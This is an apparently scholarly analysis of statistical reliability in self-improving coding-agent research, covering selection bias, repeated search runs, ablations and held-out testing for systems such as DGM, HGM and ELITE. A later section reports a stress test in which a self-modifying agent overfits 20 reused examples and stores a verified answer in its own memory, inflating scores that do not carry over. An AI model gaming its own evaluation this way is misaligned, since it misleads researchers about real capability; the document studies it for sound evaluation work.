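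Selection bias could explain the whole discrepancy. With the same noise estimate as before, a score on 50 tasks has a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. The top scorer among only ten equally able agents would then score about 7.3 points too high, the same as the drop. DGM's agents weren't equally able, so luck probably contributed less, unless many more than ten agents reached the 50-task stage.

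The other possible cause is that the search fitted the agent to the subset. It used these 50 tasks to guide o1's suggestions and to choose parents, so over many iterations it could produce an agent whose new abilities are especially useful for those tasks.

The published scores don't show which of the two explanations is right, because both predict that the best agent does better on the subset than elsewhere. The gap may not even be systematic. The difference between 38.0% on 50 tasks and 28.6% on 175 is 9.4 points, with a standard error of 7.4, so the choice of tasks could produce it by chance.

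Rerunning the best agent on the same 50 tasks would help show whether its score was lucky. Each run would cost about $4 at the paper's prices, so ten would cost about $40. If the average fell to around 31%, the original score was lucky, but if it stayed near 38%, the agent really is better at those tasks. It would still be unclear whether the search had shaped the agent to fit the tasks or had merely picked one that happened to suit them.

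DGM's gain on the full Polyglot benchmark is 16.5 points. Evaluation noise on its 225 tasks is about 2.2 points, so the difference between two runs of the same agent would have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. The gain is about five times that, so DGM did improve the agent, but 16.5 points is a better estimate of the improvement than 24.0.

### Random or representative tasks?

A subset can mislead even without selection among agents, if its tasks differ from the rest of the benchmark. DGM took 50 of its first 60 SWE-bench tasks from SWE-bench-verified-mini, a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified. Princeton's leaderboard page, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, calls this set a random subset, but EvalScope's *SWE-bench_Verified_mini* page describes it as 50 carefully selected tasks with the same distribution of difficulty, test pass rates and performance as the full benchmark.

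DGM's task list supports the second description. It has 25 tasks from Django and 25 from Sphinx, while the full benchmark covers 12 projects. A random draw of 50 tasks would almost never include only two projects. Using fewer projects probably also explains much of the drop in storage from 130 gigabytes to 5. The subset may match the full benchmark in difficulty, but a score on it will exaggerate the value of anything an agent learns that helps mainly with Django.

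Careful selection also doesn't reduce evaluation noise. On the Princeton leaderboard, two runs of one agent with Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% and 68% on the 50 tasks. A 14-point difference between identical runs would be unusual but not extraordinary with typical noise.

A random subset of tasks can estimate a full benchmark score nearly as well as a carefully selected one. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of making this estimate. On ten agent benchmarks, a random tenth of the tasks missed the full score by 5.5 points on average. The paper's own method, BestRand, draws many random subsets, runs a few cheap models on a larger pool of tasks, and keeps the subset on which those models' average scores come closest to their scores on the whole pool. It missed the full score by 4.8 points on average. With half the tasks, the error fell to 1.8 points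 for random subsets and 1.6 for BestRand.

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, asked instead whether a subset of questions ranks two models in the right order. With ten questions, no selection method correctly ranked models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, at least 80% of the time. Models with similar scores often required 250 questions, and at that size random selection did about as well as the more elaborate methods. This suggests that scoring stages with only ten tasks may also be unreliable, although the study covered exam questions and not coding agents.

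The main weakness of random selection is an occasional bad draw. *HoloCosm* (2026), another paper on shrinking benchmarks, points out that random subsets can do well on average but vary widely individually. This matters when researchers reuse one fixed subset for every evaluation, as they do in a self-improvement run. Ling and colleagues show that when models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, part of the error is a shift common to all their scores, and testing more models doesn't remove it. Agents in an archive share a base model and most of their code, so their common shift is probably large.

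Comparing the first and last agents on the same tasks largely cancels such a shift. DGM's 200 tasks also don't seem to have been unusually easy. OpenHands, a coding agent designed by people, scored 51.0% on them and 53.0% on all 500, using the same base model as DGM.

### Fewer tasks with DeltaSelect

Another approach is to look for tasks that give consistent results. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) does this for developers who want to compare two versions of a coding agent cheaply. It uses published results from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks. These cover 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, with four attempts at each task. DeltaSelect scores each attempt by the fraction of the new tests it passes, rather than as a pass or fail.

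For each task, DeltaSelect picks one of the four attempts at random for every combination and calculates how closely these results correlate with the scores on the full benchmark. It repeats this 10,000 times and ranks the tasks by the fifth percentile of the correlations, so a task ranks highly only if almost any single attempt would have been informative. Only 22 of the 113 tasks had a fifth-percentile correlation of at least 0.50. DeltaSelect then goes down the ranking and takes every task that fits the remaining budget. It converts the results to the scale of the full benchmark and gives more weight to the tasks that predict the full score best.

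Conn projects that nine tasks, each run once per agent, would be enough to detect a known 20.3-point difference between two agents. This would cost $113, compared with $3,064 for the full set of published attempts for the two agents. Running 109 tasks once would cost $741, so about a factor of four comes from dropping repeated attempts and the rest from using fewer tasks. However, Conn calculated this from the same data used to choose the tasks, and nobody ran the nine-task comparison as a new experiment. Some tasks may have ranked highly by luck, a winner's curse among tasks instead of agents.

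Conn also used eight selected tasks to improve the instructions for a coding agent, testing ten versions in 13 evaluations. The adopted version cost 58.1% less than the first and was cheaper on all eight tasks. The score rose from 36.5% to 42.4%, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time (p = 0.326). Rerunning an unchanged version moved its score by 0.7 to 4.3 points.

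That p-value doesn't account for choosing among ten versions. Conn's standard error for the difference was 5.9 points, which implies noise of about 4.2 points in each score. With that much noise, the best of ten equally good versions would score about 6.4 points above the truth, which is more than the observed rise. The bias is probably smaller than that, because Conn didn't simply pick the highest score. Low cost was the main goal, and an earlier version had scored 43.7%. The evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for a better score.

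Conn rules out using DeltaSelect to rank models or to prove that an improvement extends to unseen tasks, and has not compared it with random selection at equal cost. It is attractive for a self-improvement run because its eight tasks had about as much noise as the estimate above gives for 60 pass-or-fail tasks. But the noise estimate for the eight tasks comes from runs in another scaffold, and even if it is right, the best of 40 equally able agents would still score about 9 points too high. A search that reused the eight tasks for 80 iterations would also have many chances to overfit to them.

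### Correcting the winner's score

The simplest fix is to run the winner again and report only the new result. Luck in the old attempts doesn't affect the new ones, so the new score has no selection bias from evaluation noise. The table assumes 40 equally able agents, DGM's prices and a winner chosen on 60 SWE-bench tasks.

| Reported score | Remaining bias | Random error | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
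| Original score on 60 tasks | 9.3 points | 2.0 points | None |
| Average of the original and one new run | 4.7 points | 2.4 points | $350 |
| One new run on 60 tasks | 0 | 4.3 points | $350 |
| One new run on 200 tasks | 0 | 2.4 points | $1,170 |
| Three new runs on 200 tasks | 0 | 1.4 points | $3,500 |

Averaging the old score with the new one uses more data but keeps half the bias. Rerunning several leaders and reporting the best new score also introduces bias, because choosing the highest score again favors lucky runs. With five equally able leaders and 60 tasks, that score would be about 5 points too high. One new run on 200 tasks would have added only about 5% to the $22,000 cost of the DGM search.

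Even if the winner is scored again on the old tasks, it may just happen to suit them. Scoring it on new tasks deals with both this problem and that of lucky attempts. Hu and Tang scored the starting instructions and the current ones on 64 questions that had played no part in selection. For runs with 16 selection questions, this removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error (the root-mean-square error) from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The check took a tenth of the resources used to score candidates during the run. The remaining error is still as large as many of the gains, so detecting a small improvement would take several hundred new questions.

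When new runs are too expensive, researchers can shrink the winner's score towards the average:

corrected score = archive mean + h² × (winner's score − archive mean)

Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of Bayesian adjustment, which combines an estimate with what one expected before seeing it. Suppose that an archive's scores on 60 tasks have a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 8 points. With noise of 4.3 points, h² is 1 − 4.3²/8² = 0.71, and a winner that scored 50% has a corrected score of 30 + 0.71 × 20 = 44%. If the standard deviation were only 5 points, h² would be 0.26 and the corrected score 35%, because most of the differences between agents would be noise.

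Hu and Tang tested shrinkage on rewritten instructions, pulling each candidate's score towards the average of the candidates in the same round. With 16 questions, the winners' unadjusted lead over the other candidates was 5.0 points too high on average. After shrinkage, it was within 0.6 points of the true lead. Shrinkage was less reliable for a run's total gain. It removed most of the average error across 151 runs, but the remaining average error in individual settings ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. It also can't correct an error that all the candidates share.

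In an archive of coding agents, later agents may be better because they build on earlier improvements, so shrinking their scores towards the mean of the whole archive could hide real progress. Agents of a similar age or with the same parent provide a fairer comparison. But a few badly broken agents widen the spread of scores, which makes h² too high and the correction too small.

A third option is to choose the winner on half the tasks and score it on the other half. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of this for prompts, which repeats the split several times and averages the results so that the answer doesn't depend on one lucky split. It also spreads weight over several good prompts instead of always picking one. The usual practice is to report the winner's score on the same questions used to choose it. In tests with eleven models on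 mathematics and law questions, this gave results that were on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value. Part of that gap comes from the different ways of choosing a prompt. In simulations, the overstatement grew with the number of candidates.

Researchers could apply the same idea to an existing archive without running any agent again, using the recorded result of each agent on each task. With 60 tasks, each half has only 30, so both the choice and the score become noisier. The method also requires tasks that the search didn't use. On the search's own tasks, splitting would correct for luck in the final choice, but every agent in the archive would still descend from parents that DGM favoured for their scores on both halves.

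## What can one, three or five complete runs show?

DGM's best agent scored 50.0% on 200 SWE-bench tasks. That result could support the claim that this agent solves about half of these tasks, or the claim that DGM usually finds agents this good. More evaluation runs can test only the first claim. The second claim also depends on how much results vary between search runs, so testing it takes more of those.

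Suppose that a researcher completes R search runs and tests each final agent m times with new attempts. If the true abilities of the final agents have a standard deviation of s, and evaluation noise has a standard deviation of e, then

standard error of the method's average score = √(s²/R + e²/(R × m))

Extra evaluation runs shrink only the term with e. With a search variation of 5 points, which is an invented figure, and the usual noise of 2.4 points on 200 tasks, the formula gives:

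| Search runs | Evaluation runs per final agent | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.5 points |
| 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 3 | 1 | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 1 | 2.5 points |

Testing one agent a hundred times barely helps, while two more search runs cut the error by over 40%.

### How an early change shapes a whole run

Chance affects a search at several points. DGM draws its parents at random, and its base models generate text at a temperature of 1.0. HGM modifies and tests agents in parallel and bases each decision on the results that have arrived so far, so the order in which jobs finish can change the search. Wang and colleagues noticed that easy tasks tend to finish first, which makes agents with few results look better than they are.

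Such differences can grow because early ideas influence later ones. Robeyns and colleagues warn that this path dependence may make the outcomes of SICA runs more variable, but their main result comes from one run, so it can't show how large the effect is.

Path dependence can increase the variation between runs without changing the average gain. Suppose a search makes ten modifications, each of which adds 5 points with probability 0.5 and otherwise does nothing. If the modifications are independent, the average gain is 25 points with a standard deviation of 7.9. Now suppose a successful first modification raises each later modification's chance of success to 0.7, and a failed one lowers it to 0.3. The average gain is still 25 points, but the standard deviation rises to 13.4.

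*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports how much agents can differ after a single step. Its system, ELITE, has the current agent write seven separate modifications of itself, then merges the compatible ones into its successor, without using task scores during the search. The researchers tested the agents from one run after it ended. The starting agent solved 60.0% of 60 tasks, six of its first seven modified versions solved between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the other solved 3.3%. A search that had kept only the 3.3% version would have continued from an almost useless agent.

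### DGM's three Polyglot runs

Zhang and colleagues ran DGM three times on Polyglot. The average score was 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which they take as a sign that the results are consistent and reproducible.

The paper doesn't state which tasks these scores come from, but they are probably from the 50-task subset. Scores on 50 tasks are always even percentages, and only 38%, 42% and 42% give the reported average of 40.7% and the reported standard deviation. The main Polyglot run also scored 38.0% on the subset. It scored 30.7% on the full benchmark, which is too far below the average to be one of three scores with such a small standard deviation.

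With three runs, the standard deviation is itself a rough estimate, so the interval for the average needs a multiplier of 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96:

40.7 ± 4.30 × 2.3/√3 = 40.7 ± 5.7 points

The 95% interval for the average therefore runs from about 35% to 46%, and the one for the standard deviation runs from 1.2 to 14.5 points. Three runs that land close together could come from a very stable method or a very erratic one. The prediction interval for a fourth run's score is wider than the interval for the average, running from 29% to 52%. All these intervals assume that run outcomes follow a normal distribution, which three results can't confirm.

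Each of the three scores is also the highest its search found on the tasks used for selection. Averaging them doesn't remove the selection bias, because all three are probably too high. Their closeness also doesn't show that the three final agents were equally good. If every agent had the same true ability, the best score among 10 to 40 agents on 50 tasks would still vary by 2 to 3 points from one search run to the next. The observed variation of 2.3 points could come entirely from luck in scoring, or the method's results could vary much more and these three happened to be unusually close.

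### DGM's ablations

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to find out how much it contributes. Zhang and colleagues ran three ablations of DGM. The greedy version always modifies the highest-scoring agent. In the version with a fixed improver, the starting agent writes every modification. The version without an archive always modifies the latest working agent.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
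|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed improver | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On SWE-bench, the full system, the fixed improver and the version without an archive appear to have had one search run each. The paper doesn't report how many runs the greedy version had. Scores of 39.0% and 23.0% are possible with 200 tasks but not with 60. The greedy version's 39.7% is not possible with either number of tasks, so it may be an average, or 79 successes on 199 tasks with one result missing.

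The 11-point gap between the full system and the fixed improver could be due to chance if final scores vary enough between complete runs, and nobody has measured that variation for DGM on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how often one run each of two equally good methods would differ by at least 11 points, or by at least the 27 points that separate the full system from the version without an archive.

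| Standard deviation between runs | Chance of a gap of 11 points or more | Chance of a gap of 27 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 points | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 4 points | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 6 points | 19% | 0.1% |
| 8 points | 33% | 2% |
| 14.5 points | 59% | 19% |

The 11-point gap is statistically significant at the conventional 5% level only if the standard deviation is below 4.0 points, and the 27-point gap only if it is below 9.7 points. The Polyglot repeats are consistent with any standard deviation from 1.2 to 14.5 points, so they don't show whether either gap is significant, even assuming the two benchmarks are equally noisy.

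Zhang and colleagues have a reasonable case that the gaps are real, and they give a mechanism for each of the two main ablations. The fixed improver made progress early and then stalled, as expected if better agents also write better modifications. Without an archive, a single bad modification harms everything after it. About 51% of the full system's children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% for each of the two ablated versions. This difference would be about 2.5 standard errors if the 80 children in each run were independent, but they share ancestors, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

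The four versions also rank in the same order on both benchmarks, which would happen only once in 24 times if all four were equally good. On Polyglot, the fixed improver's 28.0% falls just below the prediction interval of 29% to 52%, the greedy version's 30.0% falls just inside it, and the 14.0% without an archive is far below it.

Together, these results are good evidence that the archive helps and moderate evidence that self-modification does. The sizes of the gaps are very uncertain. The SWE-bench comparison was also unequal in resources. Although all the runs had 80 iterations, the full run cost about $22,000 and each of the two main ablations about $10,000.

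### The smallest possible p-value

A permutation test can compare two methods with only a few runs each, without assuming that scores are normally distributed. Suppose methods A and B have three runs each. If the methods were equally good, any three of the six scores could equally well have belonged to A. There are 20 ways to choose three scores out of six. The p-value is the share of these 20 choices that favour A at least as strongly as the real results do.

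A permutation test compares the observed result with all 20 ways of labeling three of the six runs A and the other three B. In a one-sided test, the researcher predicts in advance that A will win. Even if all three runs of A then beat all three runs of B, one labeling out of 20 is that extreme, so the p-value can't go below 5%. A two-sided test counts large gaps in either direction, which doubles the minimum to 10%, so three runs per method can never give a significant two-sided result at the 5% level.

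The table also shows how large a difference must be for a standard t-test to detect it with 80% power. Unlike the permutation test, the t-test assumes normal distributions.

| Runs per method | Smallest one-sided p-value | Detectable difference, in standard deviations between runs | Detectable difference if runs vary by 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Cannot be calculated | Cannot be calculated |
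| 3 | 1/20 | 3.1 | 12 points |
| 5 | 1/252 | 2.0 | 8 points |
| 10 | 1/184,756 | 1.3 | 5 points |

Going from three runs to five greatly changes what a permutation test can show. It has less influence on the smallest effect an experiment can detect, and either number of runs would usually miss a gain of 3 or 4 points.

### Three repeats each of DGM and HGM

In November 2026, Ren and colleagues published three complete runs each of DGM, HGM and ELITE. All used the same starting agent and the same base model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DGM and HGM searched with 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The researchers then scored the final agents of all three systems on the same 60 tasks, so each task is worth 1.7 points.

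| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | 86.7% (52 tasks) | 85.0% (51) | 88.3% (53) | 86.7% |
| HGM | 86.7% (52) | 88.3% (53) | 90.0% (54) | 88.3% |
| ELITE | 86.7% (52) | 85.0% (51) | 85.0% (51) | 85.6% |

HGM's average lead over DGM is one task. Of the 20 ways to assign three of the six scores to HGM, five give it a total at least as high as its actual total, so the one-sided p-value is 25%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +5 points. If the true difference were one task, and runs kept varying by one task, detecting it would take about 16 complete runs of each method. Those runs would cost only about $1,200 in total, based on the reported costs of about $45 per DGM run and $30 per HGM run.

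Other comparisons of the two methods are just as close. With a different base model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, DGM solved 30 of the 60 tasks and HGM 29, in one run each. In the original HGM experiments, Wang and colleagues reported Polyglot scores of 30.5% for HGM, 27.1% for DGM and 25.4% for SICA, which fit 18, 16 and 15 successes on 59 tasks. HGM also led DGM by two tasks on SWE-bench Verified. HGM may well be slightly better, since it led in three of the four comparisons, but no single result is conclusive. The evidence that HGM is faster is stronger, because DGM took 2.4 to 6.9 times as long across all four.

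The repeated runs agree surprisingly well. By Wang's rule of thumb, evaluation noise is about 71% of the binomial standard error, so an agent that solves 87% of 60 tasks would have noise of 3.1 points. Three scores drawn from a normal distribution span 1.7 standard deviations on average, so three evaluation runs of one unchanged agent would typically span about three tasks. The DGM and HGM scores span two tasks and the ELITE scores span one. Three ELITE runs with Qwen-3.7-Plus scored 45.0%, 45.0% and 46.7%, which is also a span of one task, while the same rule gives nearly five. These models may be much steadier on these tasks than the rule suggests. The spread includes search variance as well as evaluation noise, so search variance was probably small here too.

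The runs may have ended close together because most of the gain was easy to find. In the first step of the ELITE run, six of seven different modifications raised the score from 60.0% to around 80%, so the starting agent probably had a weakness that almost any search would soon fix. Results could vary far more between runs of a search that depends on a rare good idea, so the small spread in these experiments shouldn't be assumed for such a search.

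Most of ELITE's ablations have only one run. For example, a version that tested the seven modified agents on 30 of the tasks and kept the best one solved 55 tasks (91.7%), compared with 51 or 52 for the full system. The prediction interval from the three ELITE runs ends at about 54 tasks, which suggests a real advantage on the tasks used for selection. But that interval depends on the unusually small spread between the three runs, and with evaluation noise of 3 points the advantage would be much less certain.

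### Five runs of Hyperagents

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran every method five times. Its system extends DGM by letting an agent rewrite the procedure that proposes modifications, which DGM keeps fixed. In one experiment, agents learned both to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper and to write reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot.

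The researchers report the median of the five runs with a 95% bootstrap interval. A bootstrap draws five scores at random from the five results, allowing repeats, and takes their median. After 1,000 such draws, the middle 95% of the medians form the interval. With only five runs, the lowest score is the median in about 6% of draws, and so is the highest. Each exceeds the 2.5% that the method cuts off at either end, so the interval simply runs from the worst run to the best. It's still a reasonable interval, since the range of five runs contains the true median about 94% of the time. It also allows a reader to recover the lowest and highest scores:

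| Version | Paper review: median (lowest to highest) | Robot rewards: median (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590 to 0.750) | 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436) |
| DGM adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 (0.570 to 0.650) | 0.348 (0.305 to 0.385) |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.510) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.090) |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) | 0.213 (0.180 to 0.348) |
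| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.560) | 0.116 (0.0 to 0.348) |

On paper review, at least three of the five runs without an archive ended at zero, but the best reached 0.560. A researcher with a single run could have reported either a complete failure or a fairly good reviewer. The starting agent scores zero because its answers aren't in the required format, so a search that never fixes this stays at zero however well the model can judge papers. An average and standard deviation would describe such all-or-nothing results poorly.

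Five runs were nevertheless enough to establish the main differences. On both tasks, the worst run of the full system beat the best run of the original DGM and of both ablations. A permutation test gives each of these comparisons the smallest possible one-sided p-value, 1/252 or 0.4%. The paper reports only p < 0.05, from a paired test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. If each pair consists of one run of each method, five pairs can't give an exact two-sided p-value below 6.25%, so the reported figure would have to come from a one-sided test or an approximation meant for larger samples. Independent runs have no natural pairing, and the unpaired permutation test gives stronger evidence here.

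Five runs were not enough to show that the full system was better at paper review than the hand-adapted DGM. The full system's median was 12 points higher, but the ranges overlap and the difference wasn't significant.

These results also support the claims about DGM's parts, because a closely related system failed in the same way when the researchers removed those parts. But the tasks were different, so the results can't confirm the size of the gaps on SWE-bench. They do suggest that searches without an archive vary especially widely, which makes DGM's single SWE-bench run without one a particularly uncertain estimate.

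On the 50-task Polyglot subset, five Hyperagents runs scored between 30.0% and 38.0%, with a median of 34.0%. That 8-point range suggests a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. If DGM varied by the same amount on SWE-bench, the 11-point gap between DGM and its fixed improver would be significant, though not by a wide margin.

Hyperagents describes its Polyglot results as comparable to the original DGM's 38.0%, but DGM's three repeats suggest that Hyperagents may have done worse. If they scored 38%, 42% and 42% on the same tasks, DGM's worst run equalled the best Hyperagents run. If the eight runs were split at random into groups of three and five, only two or three of the 56 possible splits would favour DGM this strongly, a one-sided p-value of 4% or 5%. The runs come from separate experiments, so other differences between them could also have contributed to the gap.

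### How many runs do the published results have?

The table shows how many complete search runs produced the main results and what uncertainty the researchers reported. The last row covers an ELITE ablation modelled on SIFT, a system that reduces testing by having a language model rank the proposed changes.

| Experiment | Search runs | Tasks behind the score | Reported uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
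| SICA, main experiment | 1 | 50 from SWE-bench Verified | None |
| DGM on SWE-bench | 1 | 200 | None |
| DGM on Polyglot, repeats | 3 | Probably 50 | Standard deviation |
| HGM compared with DGM and SICA | One score per method | 60 from SWE-bench Verified, probably 59 from Polyglot | None beside the scores |
| Hyperagents on Polyglot | 5 | 50 | Bootstrap interval |
| ELITE, DGM and HGM with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 per method | 60 from SWE-bench Pro | Standard deviation |
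| ELITE, DGM and HGM with Qwen-3.7-Plus | 3 for ELITE, 1 each for the others | 60 from SWE-bench Pro | Standard deviation for ELITE only |
| SIFT-style version of ELITE | 1 | 60 from SWE-bench Pro | None |

A single run can be enough to support a claim about an agent. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Mendel Gödel Machine* that their system raised the Polyglot score of a small Qwen model from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the scaffold. Evaluation noise can't explain a gain of 42.5 points, however many searches the researchers ran. But testing whether their method finds better agents than HGM, on which it builds, requires repeated searches.

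Simulation can repeat a search many times with little compute. The Mendel Gödel Machine's main new idea is to show the agent several logs together, such as its own failed attempt and another agent's attempt at the same task. In the simulation, an agent is a list of components that are either right or wrong, and it solves a task only if all the components the task needs are right. Each simulated run has new tasks and a new starting agent, and the researchers report averages with 95% intervals. Their method beat simulated versions of DGM and HGM whenever they assumed that comparing logs makes a successful fix more likely. More simulated runs would make this result more precise, but they wouldn't test that assumption or measure how much real searches vary.

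### The same problem in reinforcement learning

Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and error, faced this problem years earlier. Training depends on random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed, and papers often reported results from five seeds or fewer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a standard test found a statistically significant difference between them.

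Running more seeds was an obvious remedy, but it took a lot more computing as the tasks grew. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, looked for ways to learn more from a few runs. They trained several algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games to check how reliable the usual handful of runs had been. Conclusions based on single summary scores often differed from those based on a fuller analysis.

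They recommended bootstrap intervals instead of single numbers, and graphs that show what share of runs exceeds each score. As a summary, they proposed the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to a few extreme runs than an ordinary average and uses more of the results than a median. They also released software for these calculations, and many later papers in the field adopted it.

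Self-improvement research can use the same tools, as Hyperagents does with its intervals. But in reinforcement learning, much of the tools' strength comes from pooling results across games. Three runs on each of 26 games give 78 results, whereas three self-improvement runs on one benchmark give three.

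## Do the gains hold on tasks the search never used?

Extra search runs normally reuse the same tasks, so they can show how reliably a system reaches a high score on those tasks but not whether its agents are better at others. Using the same tasks to choose changes and to report the result is called test-set reuse. To find out how much of a gain depends on it, researchers need held-out tasks, whose outcomes never influenced the search.

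### How a search can fit its tasks without memorising answers

When researchers run the winning agent again, a lucky score falls, but gains from reusing the test set remain because the agent has become better at those particular tasks.

Suppose that an agent's changes make no difference on average across all possible programming tasks, but that each change helps with some tasks and hurts with others. Running more tests, for example, might pay off in a large project and waste time in a small one. If these effects have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across tasks, the average effect of a change on 60 particular tasks has a standard deviation of 10/√60 = 1.3 points. A search that could measure this average exactly, and kept only the changes that raised it, would gain about half a point per proposal on its own tasks and, on average, nothing elsewhere:

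gain from reuse = 0.4 × number of proposals × spread of effects / √n

The 0.4 is the average of a standard normal variable when every negative value counts as zero. For 20 proposals, the formula gives:

| Tasks used by the search | Gain on those tasks | Gain on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10.3 points | 0 |
| 200 | 5.7 points | 0 |
| 500 | 3.6 points | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0.4 points | 0 |

Each kept change builds on the last, so this gain grows in proportion to the number of proposals until the agent runs out of room to improve. The bias from picking the luckiest of many equally good agents grows much more slowly. In the earlier example, it rose by only about one point when the number of agents doubled from 40 to 80.

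Evaluation noise gives some protection, because a search can't exploit effects too small for it to measure. With the typical noise of 4.3 points in each score on 60 tasks, the gain of 10.3 points would shrink to about 2. But the calculation also assumes the search proposes changes blindly. In DGM, o1 bases each suggestion on a failed task, so the changes favour the search's own tasks from the start.

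This diagnosis step can reveal much more about the search tasks than a score can. A score on 60 tasks can take only 61 values, whereas the private tests that o1 reads contain the exact behaviour that a correct solution must have. Zhang and colleagues' manual inspection makes copied answers unlikely, but it can't rule out a change that looks general and yet helps mainly with the kinds of bugs in the search tasks. Their tests on benchmarks that the search never used, described below, are stronger evidence that the gains generalise.

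A change can do better on the search's tasks than on other tasks even if it contains no answers. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, describe an agent that adopted an instruction to check its programs against the first example in each problem. On the 40 problems used to decide whether to keep the instruction, the average share of tests passed rose from 60.5% to 64.5%. On 300 held-out problems, it fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. In one held-out problem, the program had to find the smallest and largest possible number of days off in a Martian year of n days. The first example was a year of exactly two weeks. The new agent's program handled that example correctly but ignored part-weeks when working out the maximum. It passed one of the five tests, while the old agent's program had passed all five.

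Luck also played a part. Only six of the 40 deciding scores changed, four for the better and two for the worse. On the held-out problems, answers in an unreadable format rose from 37 to 60, which could explain most of the fall.

### A stress test with twenty examples

Gao and colleagues also ran an experiment designed to provoke overfitting. The agent answered questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark in which each answer requires facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The score combines the accuracy of the answer and of the sentences cited as evidence. In each of ten rounds, the system used its results on 20 fixed examples to propose one change, then kept the change if the score on those examples rose. The researchers used another 100 examples only for testing. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds and different data splits.

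On the 20 reused examples, the average gain reached 24.4 points. On the test examples, it peaked at 5.1 points after the first round and had fallen to −2.2 by the tenth. The final figure may be indistinguishable from zero, but almost none of the apparent improvement carried over. Scores on the reused examples rose steadily, so a researcher who saw only those scores would have missed that the best agent was probably the one from the first round.

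Part of this gain was memorisation. The agent could edit its own memory, and it once stored a question about a Lady Gaga remix album with the verified answer. When the same question came up again, its score on that question went from 0 to 1. But the agent also retrieved this entry for a question about a South Korean band's debut album, because both contained the word "album", and this changed which paragraphs it read. It still gave the right answer but lost the source it needed to cite. On the full test set, adding this one memory lowered the average score from 54.6% to 48.0%, with 13 examples getting worse and none getting better.

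DGM's agents had no such store of answers, and DGM used at least 50 tasks to compare promising agents. The stress test shows how badly reusing tasks can mislead when the set is tiny and the agent can save answers, but it can't provide an estimate of that effect in DGM.

### ELITE against DGM and HGM

Ren and colleagues also test transfer in their comparison of DGM, HGM and ELITE. ELITE, the only one of the three that searches without task outcomes, reads code to decide what to change. In each generation, the base model writes seven proposals, each naming a weakness in the current agent's code and a way to fix it. It builds each proposal separately from the same parent. Scripts then check that each version compiles, loads its tools and changes only permitted files.

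Next, the model compares the surviving versions and judges which of their mechanisms work together, duplicate each other or conflict, and which are unfinished or needlessly complicated. It then writes a new agent that combines the compatible mechanisms. In one generation, one version reported whether a shell command had succeeded, another could read very long output without timing out, and the combined agent did both. If the new agent fails brief checks of its tool calls and main loop, ELITE keeps the parent. A search run lasts ten generations.

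The researchers tested all the final agents on the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks that DGM and HGM used in their searches, as well as on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 50 from Polyglot. They also tested simplified versions of ELITE. The table gives the results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the base model.

| System | Search runs | Used Pro outcomes? | Pro | Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
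| Starting agent | – | – | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 3 | Yes | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 3 | Yes | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 3 | No | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE with one proposal per generation | 1 | No | 81.7% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| ELITE keeping the version a model prefers | 1 | No | 83.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% |
| ELITE keeping the version that solves most of 30 Pro tasks | 1 | Yes | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |

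DGM and HGM gained 27 to 28 points on the tasks used in their searches and almost nothing on the others. The rest of the table doesn't support explaining this simply as overfitting to the Pro tasks.

ELITE gained 25.6 points on Pro without using any outcomes, so test-set reuse can't explain that gain. It also gained much more on Pro than on Verified or Polyglot. The version with one proposal per generation, which also used no outcomes, gained 21.7 points on Pro and zero on both other benchmarks, the same pattern as DGM's. The starting agent's easily fixed weakness probably mattered far more on Pro than elsewhere. These results show that a large gain on one benchmark and none on two others is possible without reuse, but they don't prove that DGM's gain on Pro was equally genuine.

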